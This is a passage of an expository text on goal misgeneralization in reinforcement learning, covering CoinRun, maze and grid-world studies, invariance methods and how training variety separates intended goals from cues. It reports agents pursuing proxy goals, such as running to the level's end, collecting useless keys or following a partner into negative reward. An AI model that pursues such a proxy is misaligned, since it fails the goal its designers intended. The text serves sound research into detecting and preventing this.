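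Amin and Singh describe a procedure that quickly removes the experimental ambiguity when the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will. The experimenter pairs up the possible situations and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding situation. A similar search finds the least rewarding one. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining situation and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 100 situations and an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the procedure takes about 21 experiments, 7 for each stage.

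Amin and Singh consider such a powerful experimenter unrealistic. They point out that if only some environments are available, an experimenter can do no more than try them all. They simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Their best result from a single maze was still off by more than 5 on at least one square. If the coin is at the end of every available level, no order of experiments will show whether the agent wants the coin.

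Interacting with a person does not by itself remove the learner's ambiguity. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a framework in which a person and an agent act in the same environment, so the person can actively reduce the agent's uncertainty about the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the reward remains unidentifiable because the framework considers only one environment. The paper's remedy is to use several tasks.

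### The coin is the real cause of the reward

One might object that invariance methods look for causes, so they should choose the coin. The program gives a reward when the character touches the coin, and the wall at the end of the level has no effect on the reward.

Invariance can distinguish a cause from other cues only when other things change around the cause. Arjovsky and colleagues' result that an invariant predictor uses only direct causes applies to predictors that are invariant across all environments that preserve the causal relation, including those where the coin is somewhere else. If the coin is at the end of the level in every environment, the end's relation to the reward is just as stable as the coin's.

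In their numerical example from the previous section, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect, and the method can discard X₂ only because the variance σ² differs between the two environments. If σ² were 10 in both, the best prediction from both features would be 0.091 · X₁ + 0.909 · X₂ in each environment, so it would pass the test. Its average squared error would be about 0.91, compared with 10 for the prediction from X₁ alone. The method would therefore select a predictor that relies mainly on X₂, the effect. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level predict the reward equally well, so neither has a lower error.

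Sonar and colleagues write that an agent's training environments must correspond to different interventions, meaning deliberate changes to parts of the process that produces the observations. They also warn that without some assumption linking the training environments to the test environments, finding a policy that performs well in all of them may be impossible. In CoinRun, the intervention that matters is moving the coin away from the end of the level.

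The program's code determines what causes the reward, but the training algorithm receives only the rewards. A designer who wants the agent to reach the end would write a program that rewards reaching the end, and it would produce the same training data as one that rewards collecting the coin. An algorithm that could read the code would have auxiliary information, meaning information beyond the observations, rewards and environment labels that bears on which goal is intended.

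### More levels and more environment labels

Adding more levels with the coin at the end does not help, because the two-designer proof holds for any number of them. Adding environment labels does not help either. A designer might label the levels by difficulty, by background or by the order in which the generator produced them. But the coin is at the end of every level, so no grouping can make the link between coin and end stronger in one environment than in another.

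Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training extends to every environment, provided there are enough training environments and they differ enough. Environments in which the coin is always at the end cannot differ in the way the proof requires. Take the pair (k, m) as the input, where k is again the coin's side and m is the end's side, with no noise in the answer. For each environment, the condition uses the table of average products of the features. All four entries (k·k, k·m, m·k and m·m) are 1, because k and m are always equal and are either +1 or −1.

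The condition then multiplies this table by each non-zero vector. For every such vector, the results from the different environments must span at least one dimension. The vector (1, −1) represents shifting weight from the end to the coin, which changes nothing in training, and its result is (1 − 1, 1 − 1) = (0, 0) in every environment. Any number of zero vectors spans no dimensions, so adding more environments of this kind does not help.

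In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) support this conclusion for a broader class of linear prediction problems. They prove that no amount of data identifies the stable features if the misleading ones are related to the label in the same way in every environment.

### Letting the agent experiment

An image classifier cannot choose its training pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent chooses its own actions, so it could test whether the coin matters by going to the end without it. Such a test works only if some action in training would earn different rewards under the two goals. If the coincidence is strong, no such action exists. The two-designer proof covers every action the agent might take, including deliberate experiments, so curiosity alone will not help.

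When the coincidence is weak, experiments can separate the goal from the cue, but the evidence may be hard to get. In the version of CoinRun where the coin sometimes disappears, early in training the agent often arrives late, finds no coin at the end and earns nothing. As it improves, it stops arriving late, so the coin and the end of the level become perfectly correlated in its experience.

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this effect *policy confounding* and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, can remember it, and must go to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. Once the agent has learned to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, it no longer needs the memory, because its position already shows which signal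 it received. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, then added ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. Their returns fell because they could no longer choose the correct goal.

These agents had a poor substitute for memory and not necessarily a wrong goal, but their data has the same gap. Suau and colleagues contrast their case with that of Langosco and colleagues. In CoinRun, the researchers built the correlation into the levels, whereas in the maze the agent's own behaviour helps create it. The unaltered maze already contains the routes that would break the correlation.

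Training methods differ in how much of this evidence they use. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, explains the difference with a corridor that has a key near one end and a door at the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 without it, minus 0.01 per step. The agent always starts at position 2, fetches the key and walks to the door at position 6. It can therefore learn to treat any position from 3 onwards as a sign that it has the key. An agent that has learned this tries to open the door without the key if it starts at position 6.

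*On-policy* methods learn only from what the current policy does, so once the policy settles, their data no longer includes the exceptions. *Off-policy* methods also learn from data from other policies, such as earlier, less skilled versions of the agent. This wider range of experience makes them less likely to rely on a coincidence that the current policy has created.

Suau also shows that on-policy methods can make better use of rare exceptions through the *advantage function*. It measures how much better an action turned out than the agent expected from its own, possibly simplified, description of the situation. Suppose the agent describes its situation only by its position and has the key 99% of the times it reaches the door. If we ignore the small penalty for each step, its expected return there is 0.99. Opening the door with the key earns 1, an advantage of 0.01, while trying to open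 it without the key earns 0, an advantage of −0.99. The rare failure therefore affects the network much more than any single success. If training used the returns themselves, the failure would have a weight of 0 and the agent would learn nothing from it.

In three simple environments, the agents that Suau trained with the advantage function coped with departures from their usual paths, while those trained on plain returns did not. The protection is only partial, because PPO normally uses the advantage function too, and the agents that failed on the ice were PPO agents. Suau found that details such as the amount of data in each update can significantly affect what the agent learns. But no refinement of this kind can help if the agent has the key on every arrival, because the expected return is then 1, the advantage is 0 and the update contains no information about the key.

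An agent's own experiments can therefore reveal the intended goal only if some sequence of actions in the training levels separates the goal from the cue, the agent tries that sequence often enough while it is still learning, and the training method gives weight to the result. A designer can check the first condition before training by looking at the level generator. In CoinRun as Langosco and colleagues set it up, the agent cannot reach the spot beside the wall without collecting the coin, so even an agent that tried everything would not find out whether it was being rewarded for reaching that spot or for collecting the coin.

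## Which goal does an agent pursue when training does not decide?

When the intended goal and the proxy goal earn the same reward in every training level, inductive bias and chance determine which one the agent pursues in the test levels. Shah and colleagues mention a network's random initial weights as one source of that chance.

In the one-move game, the agent predicts the right side as a·k + b·m, where k is the coin's side and m is the end's side, and training fixes only the sum a + b. Gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, still arrives at one particular pair. Suppose both weights start at zero and the end of the level is a tall wall whose signal is three times as strong as the coin's. The prediction becomes a·k + b·3m, each update changes b three times as much as a, and training stops at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The coin then contributes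 0.1 to the answer and the end contributes 0.9. The training error is zero, but when the coin and the end are on opposite sides, the agent goes to the end. If both signals were equally strong, the updates would never change the difference between a and b, so the weight that started out larger would stay larger.

### Why easier features and quicker payoffs tend to win

Researchers first measured such preferences in image classifiers, where they can make two features equally informative. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of shapes with various textures and colours, and trained networks on labels that two of these features predicted perfectly. They tested how accurately a simple readout could recover each feature from the networks' inner layers. Colour was easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. The order was the same in untrained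 networks, so training had enlarged an existing advantage. In some cases, an easy feature that was only weakly predictive of the label suppressed a harder one that predicted it better.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same label, then tested them on images that combined these features freely. Three very different types of network relied mainly on colour, and the ranking of cues hardly changed across ten random starts of each. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size took its place. Their explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. By "simple" they mean that the rule has a short description (low Kolmogorov complexity).

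*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's *predictivity*, or how well it indicates the answer, from its *availability*, or how easily the network can extract and use it. When the goal and the cue are perfectly correlated, they are equally predictive, so which one the agent pursues depends on availability. The paper found that non-linear networks were more biased towards available features than linear ones, and that the bias grew with the number of layers. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a way to measure availability on realistic data. The method calculates how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's answers on the others, uses this to find the patterns the network learns fastest, and measures how closely a feature matches them.

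A feature's availability depends on the network and its earlier training as well as on the feature itself. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this by comparing networks to speakers who shorten "airplane" to "plane". Which changes make a word easier to say depends partly on the speaker's speech organs and previous experience of language.

Agents can also favour a proxy because it offers more frequent feedback. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are *denser* than the intended goal, meaning that chances to achieve them come more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for number of descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy.

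### Four agents from 2021 and 2022

In their second maze experiment, first published in 2021, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line's position varied, so location could not serve as a cue, but the target was always both yellow and a line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. This agent would have satisfied a designer who wanted it to pursue yellow objects but not one who wanted it to pursue lines.

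Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, which ran past moved coins to the end of the level, had learned two different proxies. PPO trains an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and so guides the actor's updates. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. The two differed even though they shared most of their network and learned from the same levels, so even a critic that valued the coin correctly might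 not have produced an actor that pursued it.

In the keys-and-chests maze, where only chests gave reward, the agent collected keys it could not use. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues think density was one reason it learned to collect keys. "Collect keys" describes its goal only roughly, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who later tried automated level design on the maze, found it difficult to define a proxy goal for the game.

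DeepMind's agent, which followed a partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order and received negative reward, is a more natural case. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that it came out of earlier work on cultural transmission and that they had not designed it to fail. The agent earned reward only for its own visits to the spheres, never for staying close to the partner. But the partner always knew the right order in training, so following it saved the agent from having to search for that order. The agent was also trained on a separate task of predicting where the partner was, which may have made the partner's position especially easy to use as a feature. The agent kept following even though its observations included its past rewards, which indicated that something was wrong.

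### What the preference for yellow consisted of

The line-and-gem result seemed to show that agents generalize by colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined it in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents, starting from the original code. They noticed that the code shrinks the picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line completely in about half and the gem in only about 20%. The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence of a preference, because the agent often could not have seen the red line.

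The researchers rebuilt the game with 5 × 5 mazes and clearly visible objects in pure colours, which cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the erased lines were not the whole explanation. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights and the sequence of levels. Most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

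The cause is mainly how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both the red and the green grid. An agent can find a yellow line with either grid or both, and nothing in training favours any of these methods. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that relied on the red grid chose the yellow gem, because a green line barely registers in that grid, while agents that relied on the green grid chose the green line. On a plain black background, agents choosing between a red line and a green line split roughly evenly. An agent's choice in that test explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

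The rest of the variation remains unexplained. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, which only one grid shows, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them all to generalize alike. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the two say they do not know why. The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

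### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young asked whether a researcher who knows how an agent was trained can predict what it will pursue elsewhere. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes, earning 1 for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for every other step. The twelve possible goals combined three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents each learned a single goal. Copies of each then learned a second goal, either red or black, which gave 96 more agents. A further 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. For the test, the researchers combined four colours and six shapes into 24 objects, some new to the agents, and placed every possible pair in mazes. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs.

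The agents' choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted the choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. As with chess ratings, the difference between two objects' scores determines how likely the agent is to choose one over the other. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, but individual features varied widely in strength. An agent that had learned to reach a red cross went mainly for crosses, whereas one that had learned to reach a red diamond went mainly for red things. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were also black.

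Goals learned early tended to persist. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. Early goals could also keep later ones from being learned well. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more than before but acquired only a weak preference for crosses. Brown and Young found that the order of the stages mattered when the two goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when the goals shared none.

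Their explanatory model, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the 4.8 million weights of each network with ten hidden numbers, w. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, which depend on w and on a table S that says how quickly the agents learn to value each feature. The model gives the probability that an agent reaches an object, when the alternative is reaching nothing, as

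eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

In each stage of training, the model adjusts w to raise this probability for that stage's goal. A second term, with weight τ, rewards some randomness, which keeps the goal's value from growing without limit. If a stage runs to completion, the goal's value settles at 1/τ, and w changes by the smallest amount needed to reach it. Features that the second goal does not involve therefore keep most of their value.

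In the published fit, τ is 0.698, so a goal's value settles at 1.43. The fitted strengths are 4.52 for red and 8.88 for the cross, and the interaction between them is −0.41. After training on a red cross alone, the cross receives (8.88 − 0.41) / (4.52 + 8.88 − 0.82), or about 67% of the 1.43. The same calculation gives the following results for other training histories, with all values starting at zero and every stage running to completion.

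| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the red cross was already worth 0.60 when the second stage began, mostly because it was red. That stage had to add only 0.83, so the cross gained much less value than it would have in a new agent. The diamond kept almost all of its value.

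Brown and Young fitted one model with 57 parameters to all 298 agents. The mismatch between predicted and observed choices was 0.151 for their model and 0.368 for a model that gave every outcome the same probability. When their model considered only the last training stage, the mismatch was 0.204, so earlier stages also matter. When it ignored the order of the stages, the mismatch was 0.153, which suggests that order explains little of the overall variation. They also fitted the model to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The mismatch was 0.185, about half that of the equal-probability model (0.378). On the full data, the model correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when they counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects.

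These are good predictions for such a small model, but Brown and Young tested only one type of network and one training algorithm in one kind of maze, and they trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories can substitute for repeated seeds. That may hold for averages, but given the 2023 results, it is hard to know how much of any one agent's preferences came from its training history and how much from chance.

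### Colour in 2021, shape in 2026

The two maze studies appear to disagree about whether agents follow colour or shape, partly because their games draw objects differently. In the largest mazes of 2021, an object filled a square 2 or 3 pixels wide, which left little room for a shape, while in 2026 the square was 16 pixels wide. The colours also differed. Yellow occupies two of the three colour channels and red only one, so in 2021 an agent that relied on the green channel could hardly detect the red line, whatever it had learned about shapes. Brown and Young used colours that each occupy a single channel, apart from black.

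The question is also too coarse. Brown and Young found a preference for shape on average over many goals, but their red-diamond agent followed colour. They attribute the general preference to convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small learned filters, and cite earlier studies that found the same preference. But Hermann and Lampinen's networks were also convolutional and favoured colour. The evidence fits availability better than any fixed ranking of colour and shape. It isn't enough to show which difference between the two mazes mattered most, because nobody has changed the picture size, the colours and the network one at a time.

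### Could a designer make use of the bias?

If the bias is predictable, a designer might arrange for it to favour the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues mention a different inductive bias as one possible remedy for the line-and-gem maze, and Shah and colleagues hope that understanding these biases well enough would let designers change them. The remedy is easy in the one-move game, where making the coin's signal three times as strong as the end's would reverse the final contributions, giving 0.9 for the coin and 0.1 for the end.

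The designer would first have to know which cue competes with the goal. Making the coin more conspicuous than the wall does not help if the agent is learning to move right. The designer would also have to measure which feature this network favours in this game, since the ranking can change with the size of the picture or the colour of the background. Brown and Young measured this by placing agents in mazes that separated the features. A designer who can build such mazes for the intended goal and its cue could simply include them in training. Measuring the bias is therefore most useful if results from a simplified game carry over to a game where such tests are harder to run. The model's success in predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents is a small step toward showing that they do.

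Because early goals persist, a designer could teach the intended goal first. Suppose earlier training has given the coin a weight of 0.8 in the one-move game, and the end's signal is again three times as strong. Training on levels where the two always coincide then stops with contributions of 0.82 from the coin and 0.18 from the end, so the agent goes to the coin when they are apart. But the earlier training must have rewarded the coin in levels where the end was absent or somewhere else, so the designer would still have to supply levels that separate the two before training on levels where they coincide.

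Either way, the choice of network, picture or first task uses the designer's knowledge of which goal is intended. The agent's goal could also still vary by chance between training runs. If one run in 500 produces an agent with an unusual goal, a designer who tests 100 trial agents has about an 82% chance of seeing none. To find out what the finished agent pursues, the designer has to test that agent in levels where the goal and the cue are separated.

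## How much must the training levels vary to separate the goal from the cue?

Training on levels that separate the goal from the cue can teach an agent the intended goal, but only if there are enough of them. A 2% share helped in CoinRun, but in some other games the agents kept pursuing the cue until the share reached about 10%.

### Which kind of variety matters

New walls and monsters improve an agent's skill without determining which goal it learns. Langosco and colleagues concluded from their games that "diversity of a different sort is needed". The relation between the goal and the cue has to vary, for example by including levels where the coin isn't at the end.

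In a 2022 example that involves no reinforcement learning, Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. The letters and numbers changed between dialogues, but every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a pointless question, such as what 6 is, before answering. In the ten dialogues, asking for the needed values had always meant asking at least one question, and more variety in the letters and numbers would not have separated the two.

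Sometimes training levels vary too little because the episodes are too short. In Shah and colleagues' grid world, the agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 each time a monster caught it without a shield. Each shield destroyed one monster. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so shields were almost always worth collecting. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step tests, even after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes removed the difference, because these agents encountered situations without monsters. The short episodes gave some evidence against valuing shields for their own sake, since apples brought rewards and shields never did, but it was too weak to determine the agent's goal.

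An agent's growing skill can also produce the missing variety, but possibly too late. In another grid world from Shah and colleagues, the agent got a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was clumsy, there were always plenty of trees, so chopping better always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it cleared most of its worlds completely and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction and could not recover.

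### How much was enough in experiments

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck in levels like those in training, and a goal failure when it reached the end without the coin in levels with random coins. Goal failures became much rarer with random coins in 2% of the training levels, and rarer still with larger shares. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels, but some of those coins must have lain on the agent's path to the end anyway, so fewer than 2,000 levels gave evidence against running to the end.

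Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, placing it at random in steps of 10% of the level's length. Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else. The coin never moved far in training, but with three possible positions (80%, 90% and 100% of the way along) it was short of the end in about two levels out of three.

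The goal was harder to separate from the cue in the maze with the cheese in the corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and widened the region from size 1 to 16. As the region grew, the mouse did better in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised them, because the corner was no longer a perfect cue.

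In both experiments, however, the region remained a perfect cue. Suppose one designer wants the agent to collect the coin wherever it is, and another wants it to collect the coin only if it is in the last fifth of the level and to run to the end otherwise. Both would have given the same rewards in all of DeepMind's training levels, so the two-designer argument applies to this pair of goals. The CoinRun agents generalized as the researchers wanted, while the mice with small regions did not. The rewards did not favour one way of generalizing in either game, so the difference must come from inductive bias. A narrow range of positions can therefore be enough, but a designer should not count on it.

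In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how rare distinguishing levels could become before ordinary training failed. They varied the share of these levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. In the grid world with the cheese in the corner, and in their version of keys and chests, the agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. When the cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skill but learned the wrong goal.

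Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that the 2% share in CoinRun prevented goal misgeneralization. This is a little stronger than the original claim, which was that it led to a great improvement. As they point out, nobody had tried smaller shares in CoinRun, so the threshold there could be lower.

One plausible reason the dish was easier to unlearn than the corner is that a mouse looking for the dish must already find an object whose position varies. Such a mouse needs to learn little more to look for the cheese instead. A mouse that always goes to the corner can ignore objects altogether.

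Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested mice in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese lay. The mice performed well with the cheese in more of these positions when a larger share of their training levels separated the goal from the cue.

### Why a small share can be too small

A mouse that always goes to the corner loses no return in ordinary levels, so if 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, it loses at most about 1% of the return it could have earned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training to within some tolerance of the best return may produce such an agent if the share of distinguishing levels is within that tolerance.

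Slow learning is another reason. In the one-move game, the agent predicts the coin's side from the coin and from the end of the level. Suppose that the end's signal is three times as strong. Gradient descent first fits the levels in which the two coincide, and as the previous section showed, the end then contributes 0.9 of the answer and the coin 0.1. If the coin is opposite the end in 1% of the levels, later updates gradually shift the weight to the coin, but about 280 times more slowly than the initial fitting. At 10%, the shift is still about 29 times slower. An agent that trains for long enough ends up following the coin in either case, but one that stops when its return has nearly levelled off may not. In the game with the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made agents only slightly more robust, so extra training alone may not help much in a real game.

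### Two per cent in the one-move game

Invariance methods might help here because they use differences between environments as well as average return. Whether they help depends on what they require to be the same across environments.

Suppose the coin and the end of the level are on opposite sides in 2% of the levels in environment 2 and in none of the levels in environment 1. Always going to the side with the end earns an average reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0.98 in environment 2, which averages to 0.99. Always going to the side with the coin earns 1 in both.

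A representation that keeps only the end's side passes the constraint from Invariant Policy Optimization (Sonar et al.), which requires the same policy to be best in both environments. Going to the end wins 100% of the time in environment 1 and 98% in environment 2, while going the opposite way wins 0% and 2%. The representation fails a stricter constraint that requires the same predicted probabilities to be best in both environments, because the probability that the coin is on the end's side is 1.0 in environment 1 and 0.98 in environment 2.

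The next table extends the comparison to other shares.

| Coin opposite the end in environment 1 | Coin opposite the end in environment 2 | Average return for going to the end | Does the end pass a test on best actions? | Does it pass a test on predicted probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0% | 2% | 0.99 | Yes | No |
| 2% | 2% | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| 0% | 60% | 0.70 | No | No |

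A test on best actions rejects the end as the goal only if the coin is opposite the end more than half the time in one environment and less than half the time in the other. In the third row, the end passes both tests and only the return distinguishes the two goals. The same happens with a background colour that is equally reliable everywhere.

The penalty in IRMv1, the simplified form of invariant risk minimization, belongs with the stricter test. In the second row, the slope is zero at a = 1 in environment 1 and at a = 0.96 in environment 2. An agent that relies on the end alone does best with a = 0.98, where its total error is about 0.04 and its penalty is about 0.0008 times λ, the weight of the penalty. With λ at 1,000, the agent's loss, including the penalty, rises from 0.04 to about 0.81, while the loss from relying on the coin stays at zero. The penalty adds no evidence, but it makes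 the existing evidence count about 20 times as much, which could matter to an algorithm that stops when the remaining gains look small. At λ = 1, the loss from relying on the end rises by only 2%.

The penalty can change which solution is best if the agent sometimes misperceives the goal. Suppose the agent misreads the coin's side in 5% of the levels in both environments. Following the coin earns 0.95 and following the end earns 0.99, so ordinary reward maximization will favour the end however long training lasts. A strict constraint on predicted probabilities rules out following the end but allows following the coin, which is right 95% of the time in both environments. In levels where the coin is always opposite the end, the agent that follows the coin still earns 0.95, while the agent that follows the end earns nothing. A constraint on best actions does not help, because both solutions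 satisfy it and following the end earns more in training.

An invariance penalty helps separate the goal from the cue only if the cue's reliability differs between environments and the penalty responds to that difference. It adds nothing when the cue is equally reliable everywhere, whether at 100% or 98%. The penalty matters most when the agent perceives the intended goal less clearly than the cue.

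The stricter test is also difficult to apply to agents. In an agent trained with PPO, the natural prediction to constrain is the critic's estimate of future reward, but the actor does not always pursue the outcomes to which the critic assigns high value.

### How much data a small difference requires

A difference between environments is useful only if it can be detected in the training data. Suppose a cue matches the right answer in 80% of the levels in one environment and 82% in another. For this difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling it from chance, each environment needs about 3,100 levels. If the second figure is 84%, about 740 levels are enough. Doubling the difference cuts the number needed to about a quarter.

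Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this rule for a class of linear prediction problems. The input has d features, of which s are stable and the rest are misleading. The label Y is a weighted sum of the stable features plus noise. Each misleading feature equals Y times a coefficient, plus noise, and only these coefficients can change between environments.

Their *separation parameter*, γ, measures how much the environments differ. For each misleading feature, they take its average value for given values of the stable features and find the largest gap in that average between any two environments. γ is the typical size of this gap for the feature where it is widest. In the linear model, γ is the largest difference in any coefficient between two environments. If one misleading feature has a coefficient of 0.9 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, and the other features' coefficients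 differ less, γ is 0.4.

When the coefficients are the same in all environments, γ is zero and every environment has the same data distribution. Any set of features, stable or misleading, then has the same relation to the label everywhere and passes the invariance test. This is why no amount of data helps in the result mentioned earlier. The proof assumes that environments can differ only in their coefficients. In the numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, γ would also be zero, because the effect X₂ equals X₁ on average in both environments. But those environments differ in the amount of noise, which was enough to show that X₂ is misleading.

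When γ is above zero, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

s(d − s) / (E · γ²),

where E is the number of environments. With fewer than half the critical number, every possible method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice as many, some method exists whose error shrinks steadily as data accumulate. At a fixed number of examples per environment, doubling γ achieves as much as quadrupling the number of environments, so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones. The result relies on several regularity conditions, and the method that achieves the bound may be too slow to use.

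It also assumes that the environments differ in enough directions. Suppose there are two misleading cues, with coefficients 1 and 0.4 in the first environment and 0.5 and −0.1 in the second. Each coefficient changes by 0.5, so γ is 0.5 and both cues look unreliable. But the first cue minus the second has a coefficient of 0.6 in both environments, so a predictor can use this combination and pass the test. A third environment with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4 rules out this combination, because its coefficient there is 0.1.

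Zhou and colleagues prove that the stable features are almost always identifiable under a full-rank condition, which requires the differences between environments to cover every direction among the misleading features. Since E environments provide at most E − 1 independent differences, the condition requires at least d − s + 1 environments, one more than the number of misleading features. With 16 misleading features, that is 17 environments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer environments may be enough if the misleading features vary in a simple pattern. In CoinRun, for example, the direction, the position and the wall all mark the same place, so moving the coin away from that place separates it from all three at once.

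Even with enough variation and data, the stable features may be computationally hard to find. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which trying every candidate finds these features from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can do so. Their proof assumes that a certain kind of sparse search problem is hard, which nobody has proved. They stress that these are worst cases, not typical ones. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

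### Tests on simulated data and images

In the simulations, Zhou and colleagues scored each method by the share of its selected features that were truly stable. The standard set-up had 20 features, 4 of them stable, and 4 environments. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the score from 0.20 to 1.00. Choosing 4 of the 20 features at random would also score 0.20 on average, so at γ = 0.1 the method did about as well as chance. Other changes helped less. Ten times as many examples raised the score from 0.70 to 1.00, and a tenfold stronger signal relative to the noise raised it from 0.75 to 0.93. These comparisons start from different baselines, so they do not rank the factors exactly, but they fit the prediction that more data cannot easily make up for too little variation.

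The image experiments used coloured digits, face photographs in which gender was a misleading cue for blond hair, and bird photographs in which the background was a misleading cue for the type of bird. Each entry below is a method's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

| Images | Method | Low variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Ordinary training | 54% | 76% |
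| Coloured digits | Invariant risk minimization | 61% | 84% |
| Faces | Ordinary training | 76% | 89% |
| Faces | Invariant risk minimization | 82% | 90% |
| Birds | Ordinary training | 68% | 84% |
| Birds | Invariant risk minimization | 74% | 86% |

Increasing the variation in the training data helped much more than changing the training method. With low variation, invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training by 6 or 7 points. Moving to high variation improved ordinary training by 13 to 22 points.

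The labels "low" and "high" are only loosely related to γ, however. For the photographs, low variation meant all the environments shared a misleading correlation of strength 0.9, and high variation meant this shared correlation was gone. That left much less to mislead ordinary training, and its gap to invariant risk minimization shrank to 1 or 2 points.

For the digits, γ was the difference between environments in how often the researchers flipped the colour. With two training environments and a difference of 0.8, the average flip rate must lie between 40% and 60%, so colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data. Ordinary training could therefore benefit from the variation too. When variation was high, invariant risk minimization kept a clear lead only on the digits, where it was 8 points ahead.

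### Why did the invariance method win with no variation at all?

The most puzzling result in the table is that invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training by 7 points on coloured digits with low variation, even though γ was zero there. Both methods' accuracy varied by about 2 points between training runs, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues do not explain it.

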